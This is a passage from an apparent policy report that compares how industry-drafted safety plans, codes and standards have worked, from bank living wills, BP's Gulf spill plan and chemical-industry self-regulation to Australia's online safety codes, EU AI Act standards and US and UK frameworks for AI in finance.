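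If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both find that a bank's plan is not credible, the bank must correct it by a deadline. If it doesn't, they can require it to hold more capital or more cash, or restrict its growth and activities. If the bank still hasn't produced an acceptable plan after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business. The two regulators have to act jointly, so the formal penalties were not available in 2014, when the FDIC judged the plans of 11 large banks not credible but the Federal Reserve did not make the same finding.

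In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected five of the eight plans from the largest domestic banks: those of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The banks had until October to correct them. Four succeeded, but in December the regulators decided that Wells Fargo had not fixed two of its three deficiencies. They barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it did. The regulators lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after Wells Fargo submitted a better plan.

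The banks changed their organisation as well as their documents. They set aside cash for the subsidiaries that would need it in a crisis, arranged for parent companies to support those subsidiaries before a bankruptcy, and simplified their legal structures. They also rewrote contracts so that shared services such as computer systems would keep running. Other new rules on capital and cash pushed banks in the same direction, so the living wills were not responsible for all of these changes. Still, regulators named specific defects and the banks fixed them within months, much more than happened after any of the sector AI documents described earlier.

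Later reviews were milder. In 2017 and 2019 the regulators found no deficiencies in the eight plans, only lesser "shortcomings" in four plans and then six. In 2024 the FDIC thought Citigroup's plan had a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered the problem only a shortcoming. It was treated as a shortcoming because both regulators must agree to find a deficiency. This requirement protects banks from one overzealous regulator, but it also lets the more lenient one decide the outcome when they disagree.

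None of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether their plans would work. The banks that failed in 2023 were smaller. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, and its parent company did not have to file a plan for joint review, partly because Congress had relaxed the law in 2018. The bank did file a separate plan with the FDIC in December 2022, and it collapsed three months later after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the normal insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading.

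These failures are weak evidence about the largest banks' plans, but they do suggest that governments may abandon a plan in an emergency. Switzerland had prepared to wind up Credit Suisse under Swiss resolution rules. When the bank was close to collapse in March 2023, the authorities instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS with public financial support. The plan may well have been workable, but officials did not want to test it during a crisis.

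### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

BP also had an approved plan. US law requires offshore oil companies to show how they would respond to a spill, and in 2009 the Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator of offshore drilling, accepted BP's regional plan for the Gulf of Mexico. In the plan, which ran to almost 600 pages, BP claimed that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day.

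On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The government estimated the flow at up to about 62,000 barrels a day. BP had claimed it could recover far more than that, but skimming vessels recovered only about 3% of the oil. Ships can have enough pumping capacity on paper to collect a very large spill and still fail to reach oil that has spread thinly over rough water.

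A careful reader could have spotted problems in BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico without any technical knowledge. The plan listed walruses among the Gulf's vulnerable wildlife, though none live there, and named as an expert adviser a scientist who had died in 2005. Congressional investigators found that Exxon Mobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had almost identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses. The regulator had the power to reject all of these plans but evidently did not read them closely enough to do so.

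The sociologist Lee Clarke had described such plans a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999) and called them "fantasy documents". They included plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such disasters to know what would work, but companies and governments had to show they were in control before the public would let them go ahead. They therefore compared the disasters with something familiar. For example, they treated a large spill as a bigger version of a small one, for which they had boats and procedures. The plans reassured people and made the planners look competent, whether or not anyone could carry them out. The planners often believed in the plans themselves, so Clarke's argument doesn't depend on dishonesty.

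Even an unrealistic plan does some good, because it gives people a list of contacts and a reason to buy equipment, but it can also make a dangerous activity seem safe enough to permit. Unrealistic plans are easier to recognize after a disaster than before one, when they may look like sound plans. The best check beforehand is to ask whether anyone has ever done what the plan promises. For example, a hospital that plans for its doctors to take over whenever its AI system fails could switch the system off for a day to see whether they can.

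People who do the work can help with such checks. A deckhand would know how skimmers perform in high waves, and a nurse would know whether anyone still has time to read the original record. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes that offshore workers in Britain and Norway have formal roles in developing, reviewing and carrying out safety regulations, but it did not judge whether those countries' systems are safer.

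### Why some plans did more than others

The power to reject a plan mattered only when regulators examined plans closely enough to use it. BP's regulator had that power, and bank regulators had it in principle for several years before 2016. It began to matter for the banks when two agencies agreed on specific faults, set a deadline, and then penalised the one bank that missed it. A government that sets up a reviewer for AI plans should therefore give it staff who can understand the systems, and perhaps require it to publish how many plans it sends back.

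Measurement also mattered, though it didn't have to be perfect. The juice rule required a reduction that a laboratory could test, and factories had to report their toxic releases every year. BP gave a figure for recovery, but nobody had tested it under realistic conditions. An AI plan could set a maximum rate at which summaries omit allergies, and the reviewer could check this by comparing a random sample of summaries with the original records. Such a test would also catch errors like the one at San Bruno, where the plan matched the company's records but the records were wrong.

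The effect Bennear found faded, so a government should expect the first AI plan to achieve more than the fourth. It could ask for a new plan when a supplier replaces a model or a serious accident happens, instead of every year. That would also save effort. A participant at the conference behind Coglianese and Nash's paper guessed that one federal rule on chemical accidents took up close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

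No study has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. The cases also differ in whether a reliable remedy already existed, which regulators can't control. Pasteurisation had worked for more than a century before the juice rule, while nobody had a good way to make raw oysters safe or to collect oil from the open sea. Where a proven precaution exists, governments may get more safety by simply requiring it, as the food processors suggested for juice. A duty to plan is most useful where cheap improvements exist but only the firm can find them, as in the factories that Bennear studied.

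## Whom do industry-written standards and codes serve?

Individual juice makers, pipeline operators and banks wrote their own safety plans. An industry can also write a single code or standard for all its members, which is closer to a sector plan. How well a code or standard protects the public has depended largely on who could reject it. Nobody outside the American chemical industry could reject its Responsible Care programme, and the programme doesn't appear to have reduced pollution. Australia's online safety regulator rejected weak codes, and stricter rules followed. European standards for AI must pass several outside checks, but they fell behind schedule, and the EU has postponed the duties they were meant to explain.

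### Responsible Care

The trade association for American chemical manufacturers created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after Bhopal and other accidents had badly damaged public opinion of the industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required its members to take part in the programme, which was meant to improve the industry's safety and environmental performance as well as its image.

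Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any specific results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

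King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the same federal database of toxic releases as Bennear but giving more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. About a tenth of the firms were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. To make the facilities comparable, King and Lenox predicted each one's emissions from its size and type of product, then scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

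Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. Their scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' scores, where one point is a standard deviation among similar facilities. In a separate calculation of total emissions, the annual rate of cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 for non-members, but by only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it.

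A second method, which followed changes within each firm, found no statistically significant effect on members' scores. Few firms joined or left during the study, so this method had little data on the effect of membership. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. They could rule out a benefit with more confidence. The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but members did not cut theirs faster than other companies.

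The companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that King and Lenox couldn't observe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if regulators put pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, Dow might be more likely to join Responsible Care, but that pressure would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

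They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and mostly found no effect. It is safer to conclude that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it increased it.

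Membership does seem to reduce accidents, though estimates of the effect differ widely. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. A simpler method, which matched similar plants, gave an estimate of 0.66 per 100. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

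The most plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. These results fit Braithwaite's expectation that voluntary programmes would deal mainly with violations that cost a company money. A voluntary AI code for banks might similarly do more to catch fraud, which banks often have to pay for, than to stop systems from wrongly freezing customers' accounts.

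### What certification added

When Lenox presented further research on Responsible Care in 2002, the programme's defenders replied that it had already changed, with a modernised management system replacing the old codes and a new security programme requiring outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the association required outside certification for the whole programme. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

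Later studies give little support to that view. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. It found no discernible effect on emissions in data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examined accidents at 1,460 facilities over almost the same period and found no significant effect on them.

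According to an earlier draft by the first team, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its facilities to check that it had a management system and could demonstrate progress. They did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. Certification also had less to add by 2002, because government rules then covered 75% of the activities in the programme's original codes, up from 13% in 1988.

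Outside auditors need specific results to check. An auditor of a hospital's AI plan could confirm that the hospital has an AI committee, a policy and a training course without counting how often its AI-written patient summaries leave out allergies. The AI guidance that coalitions of hospitals and technology companies have written for health care could have the same weakness.

### When one company's accident hurts them all

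The American nuclear industry also polices itself, apparently with more success. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and assesses their power stations. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees called his book on the subject *Hostages of Each Other* because a meltdown at one company's reactor could turn the public against every other reactor.

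Chemical companies also shared a reputation, which is why they created Responsible Care. But King and Lenox note that pollution hurts a chemical company only if it affects what people think of the industry. The industry's trade association can therefore help members by improving public relations as well as by reducing pollution, whereas advertising would do little to help a nuclear company after a meltdown.

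Nuclear power also had the advantage of fewer companies, which competed less because government controlled much of their business. INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a regulator that could close a plant and that Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice INPO gave the commission its own assessment of a company, and the commission carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO was therefore only partly voluntary, and its results can't be credited to peer pressure alone.

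Airlines have a similar interest in one another's safety, since a crash can make passengers nervous about flying with anyone. In the United States, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration work through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and agree on improvements. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry groups were key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, and that similar groups could help manage the risks of the most advanced AI. The aviation team's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of better aircraft and stricter rules.

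Like nuclear operators, the companies that develop the most advanced AI are few, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. Most organisations that deploy AI are less exposed to one another's failures. If an AI summary leaves out a patient's allergy at a hospital in Leeds, patients in Bristol will probably never hear about it, so a Bristol hospital has little reason to inspect the one in Leeds. Grid operators have more reason to inspect one another because one company's error can cut off its neighbours' power, and their industry already drafts its own reliability standards. Before a government relies on an industry to police itself, it should ask whether the industry's members would suffer from one another's failures.

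### Australia's power to replace a code

Australian law lets the online industry draft its own rules, but a regulator decides whether to accept them. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the regulator, called the eSafety Commissioner, asks trade associations to draft codes on illegal and age-restricted material. She can register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard for that part of the industry, according to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*.

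A registered code applies to all companies that provide the service, including foreign companies with Australian users. A company can't escape the code by leaving its trade association, as it could with Responsible Care, which could bind only members. This removes one form of the free riding that weakens voluntary agreements.

In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told industry associations to draft codes on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. They submitted drafts in November, received her objections in February 2023 and sent final versions of eight codes on 31 March. She accepted five of them. The table shows what happened to each group and is based on eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

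| Services | Outcome | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet access, equipment | Codes registered in June 2023 | 16 December 2023 |
| Search engines | Code sent back, then registered in September 2023 | 12 March 2024 |
| Websites, apps and file storage | Code rejected, regulator's standard registered in June 2024 | 22 December 2024 |
| Messaging, email, dating and online games | Code rejected, regulator's standard registered in June 2024 | 22 December 2024 |

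The rejected code for websites, apps and file storage would have required high-risk websites, but not storage services such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive, to look for known images of child sexual abuse. Offenders often share such images through storage services by giving one another their login details. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) records that the regulator asked for storage services to have the same duty during drafting. The associations refused, citing "privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings".

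Privacy is a serious objection to a company searching people's photographs. eSafety replied that the usual tools compare a digital fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of images that specialists have already identified as abuse, and don't examine what the picture shows. Many companies, including some large storage services, already used these tools, so the code would have required less of them than they were doing voluntarily.

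eSafety found a second gap. The code required storage services to have policies against illegal material, but excused them from enforcing those policies if they considered themselves unable to review what users had stored. The regulator worried that companies would judge what was possible by how their systems already worked, and would not redesign them. A software supplier could make the same argument about AI. It could build a tool for summarising patients' records that keeps no log of its changes, and then explain that it can't investigate errors because it has no log.

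Inman Grant sent the search engine code back because search engines were changing while the associations drafted it, a problem that any sector plan for AI will face. Search companies had announced that they would add generative AI, which could produce the kind of material the code was supposed to limit. eSafety judged the draft "not fit for purpose" and gave the industry four weeks to revise it. A reviewer who could only accept or refuse the code at the end of a fixed timetable would have had to approve an outdated code or start again.

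The fallback rule worked, but almost 19 months passed between the rejection of the two codes and the start of the regulator's standards, partly because the law required public consultation on the drafts. During that time, storage and messaging services had no binding rules of this kind, while social media companies already had them. An industry that expects such a delay may do better by submitting a weak code and waiting for the rejection than by accepting strict rules at once. A government could reduce this incentive by having a simple interim rule ready before drafting begins.

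### How the codes came to cover chatbots

The second set of codes shows how much regulators may have to push. In July 2024 eSafety asked eight sections of the industry for codes to protect children from pornography, extreme violence and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. After several extensions, the industry submitted nine drafts in February and March 2025. In April, Inman Grant wrote that none was good enough and set a final deadline of 20 May. She accepted three in June, asked for better protection from AI companions in the others, and threatened to write standards if she didn't get it, according to eSafety.

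She registered the remaining six in September. They took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia Phase 2 Online Safety Codes registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025). AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* explains that general chatbots such as ChatGPT don't have to check users' ages but need safeguards against sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. Chatbots that advertise sexual conversation must check that their users are adults. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

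Here the threat of a fallback rule probably changed the text, as the bargaining models predict. The regulator had used it two years earlier, so the industry had good reason to believe it. But the final codes were not necessarily expensive for the largest companies. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, Inman Grant says they contain good practices "already in use by many major services" and extend them to the rest of the industry. This is useful, especially when careless small companies run some of the riskiest chatbots, but it also lets the strongest firms help write a rule that is more expensive for their competitors.

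Inman Grant also defends the codes as measures that the industry considers proportionate and feasible. Child protection campaigners have seen this as a defect. ChildFund's *Co-regulation fails young people* (2022) argued that industry's drafts would protect children less than codes written by regulators elsewhere. Its examples included weaker protection for 16- and 17-year-olds and permission to collect children's precise location. ChildFund wanted Australia to stop relying on co-regulation for technology companies, partly because of their record of undermining new rules. The paper was written before the regulator had rejected any drafts, so it is better evidence about what industries offer first than about the codes that Australia finally adopted.

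It is too early to tell whether children are safer. In October 2025 eSafety used its legal powers to question four companion chatbot services, and it later reported that none had meaningful age checks. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. After the questions arrived, Character.AI introduced age checks and removed its chat function for under-18s, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai stopped offering free chats. Nomi promised further age checks.

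These changes were more concrete than most of what followed the voluntary plans in Britain and the United States. But the companies were facing both the regulator's questions and the approaching codes, and Character.AI was also fighting lawsuits in the United States. A paywall is also an unreliable age check, and Australian users may have moved to other services.

Australia has since passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care, which makes technology companies themselves responsible for preventing harm. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026. The lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot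 restrictions*. That risk is hard to capture in a list of banned material. A general duty can cover harms that nobody foresaw when drafting a code, but companies will know less precisely what they have to do.

### How a European standard acquires legal force

The EU's AI Act gives industry a less visible role. Legislators wrote the duties for high-risk systems in broad terms, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and left the technical details to standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how such a standard is developed.

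1. The European Commission sends a request that lists the parts of the law needing standards and sets target dates. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas.
2. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accept the request and pass it to a joint committee on AI known as JTC 21. Its working groups write the drafts.
3. The drafters add an annex that matches each requirement in the standard to a provision of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
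4. National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.
5. The EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Until then it has no special legal effect.

A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts an AI system on the market, can ignore the standard and prove in its own way that it meets the law. But if it follows a cited standard, it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. The presumption is valuable because providers certify their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as AI in education. The main exception is remote biometric identification, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025). If a standard is weak, a weak system could be presumed to comply and go on sale without outside inspection.

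Lewis and colleagues report that large multinational companies supply most of the people who write standards, because the work is slow and technical and only they can afford teams of experts for it. Charities, universities and small firms struggle to keep up. JTC 21 can also adopt international standards written by experts from all over the world, which may further reduce the influence of weaker European groups.

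The procedure also favours technical subjects over legal and ethical ones. The standards organisations' guidelines keep legal compliance out of a standard's main text, and ethics and fundamental rights are mostly covered in non-binding technical reports. A standard may therefore contain detailed instructions for testing an AI system for errors but much less guidance on when its use would be unfair. Reading a standard also usually costs money. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires free access to harmonised standards, but the international standards bodies have challenged this in court because sales fund their work.

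This is good evidence that large companies have an opportunity to influence the rules, but it doesn't show that they have weakened any particular rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's involvement could weaken the limits on AI systems that act with little supervision. To show that this had happened, someone would need to compare successive drafts and find out who asked for each change.

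Standards bodies have two main answers to the charge of corporate influence. The first is that industry has the technical knowledge. Engineers who build AI systems know how those systems fail and which tests are practical, while officials writing the tests without them might demand measurements that no laboratory can make. The second is that a standard needs broad agreement and then a vote by national bodies, so no single company can dictate it.

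Consensus protects small companies from a single dominant one, but it protects patients and borrowers much less, because even fierce competitors may agree that they don't want an expensive test. A standard that needs general support from manufacturers is unlikely to include a requirement that most of them oppose. The Commission's consultants can object if the draft doesn't match the law, but broad legal wording lets them accept a modest test.

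### Late standards and a later law

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards were behind schedule. The EU's member governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. In December 2026, a company selling a high-risk system in Europe has about a year before the first of these duties applies.

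Much of the difficulty is technical. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard needs tests that different laboratories can repeat with the same result, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question. They suggest testing whether a measured property stays stable across many runs. For example, a laboratory could have a model summarise the same patient records 100 times and check that how often the summaries omit allergies stays within a set range. Writing such tests for every kind of high-risk system takes time, even if everyone involved wants to finish.

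Still, the delay postponed the law for the companies that help to write the standards. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, but when the standards ran late, the EU moved the deadline. In Australia, by contrast, the regulator responded to a failed code with a stricter rule. Companies in Europe got more time, which gives them less reason to hurry in future, whether or not any of them tried to cause the delay.

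Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can't set limits on errors for every industry, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that each sector add its own limits to the general methods. Without those limits, a supplier could accurately measure and document how often its hospital software leaves out an allergy, yet have no maximum to meet. A sector plan could set that maximum, provided a health regulator could reject the industry's figure and set a lower one.

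## What would a sector plan add in finance?

Banks already have to control many of the risks that a sector plan for AI would cover. Supervisors look at how banks test models, choose suppliers and keep services running, and in Britain they can hold individual managers responsible for failures. The largest gap in this oversight is in risks that banks share. If many banks rely on one AI model, none of them can measure or reduce the resulting risk alone. In 2026 the industry helped to shape two documents on AI in finance, one American and one British. Both touch on shared risks, but neither requires banks to address them.

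### The rules banks already follow

British supervisors apply general rules to AI instead of a separate AI rulebook. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank names an individual to answer for each key area of its business, and that person must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. Operational resilience rules require the bank to identify services whose failure would cause intolerable harm, limit how long each may be out of action, and test whether it can stay within the limit. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank must also act to deliver good outcomes for customers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examines how well these rules fit AI in consumer finance. It was commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers.

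Suppose an AI system at a British bank wrongly freezes 2,000 customers' accounts for three days. The responsible manager would have to show that the bank had taken reasonable care to test and supervise the system. The bank might also have to explain why customers went without their money for longer than its own limit allowed. It couldn't just blame the model's supplier, because a bank is responsible for managing its suppliers' failures. A sector plan that told banks to put someone in charge of AI, or to prepare for outages, would therefore add little.

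American rules have a wider gap. Banks there have long followed guidance on model risk, which is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 version of this guidance, known as SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers the testing, validation and monitoring of models, including those from outside suppliers. But it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to a statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not to an AI agent that reads an invoice and pays it.

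Banks may also disregard the guidance for models it does cover, since "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". For excluded systems, each bank chooses controls in line with its own risk management, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out agentic AI for themselves. The regulators have promised to ask banks how they use it. Other banking law still applies. Before the change, GAO found that American regulators were overseeing AI through their existing frameworks, though the credit union regulator had only limited tools.

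### The American framework and its 230 controls

Two months before the regulators excluded generative AI from their guidance, the US Treasury released a voluntary framework that covers it. The Treasury worked through a committee of regulators and the industry's Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, and more than 100 financial firms took part. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the framework, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help using it.

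The U.S. Department of the Treasury wanted banks to use more AI and to use it safely. In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it said it expects the framework to support "quicker and more widespread adoption". An earlier release, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, promised practical help "rather than prescriptive requirements". These aims resemble those of the British champions, but the Treasury described in much more detail what a careful bank would do.

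A bank first answers a questionnaire about matters such as the effect of AI on its business, its use of outside suppliers and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages. A bank at the "initial" stage has 21 control objectives, or short statements of what it should do, to consider. A bank at the "embedded" stage, where AI makes autonomous decisions in critical work, has all 230. This grading saves a small credit union a lot of work, but each bank grades itself, so one that understates its use of AI gets a shorter list.

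In the 2024 federal risk assessments, no agency fully linked its precautions to particular risks. The framework corrects this by matching every control objective to a risk statement. But KPMG notes that the framework is not a risk assessment, so each bank still has to estimate how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do.

One control, Manage 3.1.5, calls for a bank to monitor the AI risks of third-party resources, including contracts and whether suppliers keep to them, according to a summary by Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). A companion guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, lists the questions the firm expects bank examiners to ask about a control. The answers below are invented, for a bank that buys the model behind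 a payment agent.

| Examiner's question | What the bank could show |
|---|---|
| Who owns the control? | The head of business payments |
| Where does the bank apply it? | In a contract that requires 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model |
| What system enforces it? | Payment software that blocks any model version the bank has not approved |
| What evidence shows that it works? | A log of blocked versions, and test results for each approved one |
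| How does the bank detect gradual changes in performance? | It runs the same 500 test invoices every week |
| How does it test its dependence on the supplier? | It switches the model off for a day twice a year |

Lowenstein Sandler warns that an answer found only in a "policy binder" would be weaker than one found in a system log. A bank with all six answers would have a real safeguard. But another bank could reasonably claim to meet the same objective by reviewing its contracts once a year, because the wording sets no notice period, test or maximum error rate. KPMG says the guide's examples are illustrative and that banks should weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

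No bank has to use the framework, and nobody outside the process had to approve it, but it may still gain some practical force. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) expects it to influence examinations, audits and contract negotiations, and Lowenstein Sandler thinks examiners will use it as a checklist. Both are law firms with an interest in getting banks to take it seriously. Their forecasts about federal examiners also look less convincing since April, when regulators promised not to criticise banks for ignoring the regulators' own guidance. State regulators could still adopt the framework, and a large bank could write parts of it into a contract with a software supplier.

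### What British bankers asked for

The UK government published its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* on 14 July 2026 as part of the AI Champions' series. The plan doesn't name its authors. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* identifies the champions for finance as Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. The table sorts the plan's ten recommendations by main effect and gives the priority the plan assigns to each.

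| Type | Recommendation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Common wording to show customers which AI guidance is regulated | High |
| Safeguard | Sharing of AI incidents and near misses | Medium |
| Safeguard | Outside assessment of AI suppliers | Medium |
| Safeguard | Standards for payments by AI agents | High |
| Request to government or regulators | Clearer and more accessible guidance for firms | High |
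| Request to government or regulators | An FCA review of financial advice from general chatbots | High |
| Request to government or regulators | Faster use of powers over critical suppliers | High |
| Request to government or regulators | Help in recruiting firms to a skills agreement | High |
| Request to government or regulators | A skills plan for the sector | High |
| Relaxation | Easier visas for AI specialists | Medium |

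This plan addresses risk more directly than the champions' other plans, perhaps because banks are used to thinking about risk and lose money to fraud. But the first three safeguards are voluntary, and industry would lead the work on the fourth, with legislation where needed. The two safeguards that deal most directly with failures in AI systems, incident sharing and supplier assessment, have only medium priority.

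Some of the requests would protect customers, mainly by putting duties on companies other than banks. The plan objects that banks face strict obligations when they give advice while general chatbots such as ChatGPT don't. The objection is commercial, but customers have reason to share it. In a survey for the Mills review, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. Mills also recommended that the FCA review the subject within three to six months, so this part of the bankers' plan mostly added support for action rather than new ideas.

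Supplier assessment could both add a safeguard and loosen the requirements on banks. At present, each bank checks a model before buying it. Under the proposed scheme, one qualified assessor would examine the supplier, and regulators might let every bank that used the model rely on the certificate as evidence of basic checks. This would avoid a lot of duplicated paperwork, and a specialist might do a better job than a small bank.

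Having a single assessor certify models would also remove some chances to find a fault. Suppose ten banks test a model independently and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a single assessor would need an 89% chance of noticing it to match them. The other banks benefit only if the one that finds the flaw tells them, which makes incident sharing more valuable than its medium priority suggests. The plan would keep each bank responsible for how it uses a certified model, so some independent testing should continue.

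### How supervisors responded

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, criticised the supervisors for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Jones, *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*, 2026). The committee wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI. It also asked for FCA guidance, before the year was out, on what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and on how well senior managers must understand these systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026).

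The Mills review, published in July, was more favorable to the existing rules, finding the framework sound but in need of gradual adaptation. The review drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for a change to the Senior Managers Regime. Firms' satisfaction with a rule is weak evidence that it protects customers, and Mills was himself leaving a career as a regulator. But his account of where the rules are under strain is specific enough to be useful.

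Mills describes five roles for a person working with AI. An operator uses it as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant takes its recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what it does within set limits. Mills thinks personal accountability works well in the first three roles but becomes hard to exercise in the last, when a manager may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. Resilience rules come under strain even when staff use AI only as a tool, because their bank may depend on the same few suppliers as every other bank.

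Mills recommended seven priorities, including AI tools that would let the FCA look for problems across many firms at once, and closer coordination between authorities. The FCA's leaders can decline any of these recommendations. In its response, the FCA defended its approach of setting principles and outcomes. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026 while keeping the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged. Examples would help banks interpret their duties but would not meet the committee's request for stress tests.

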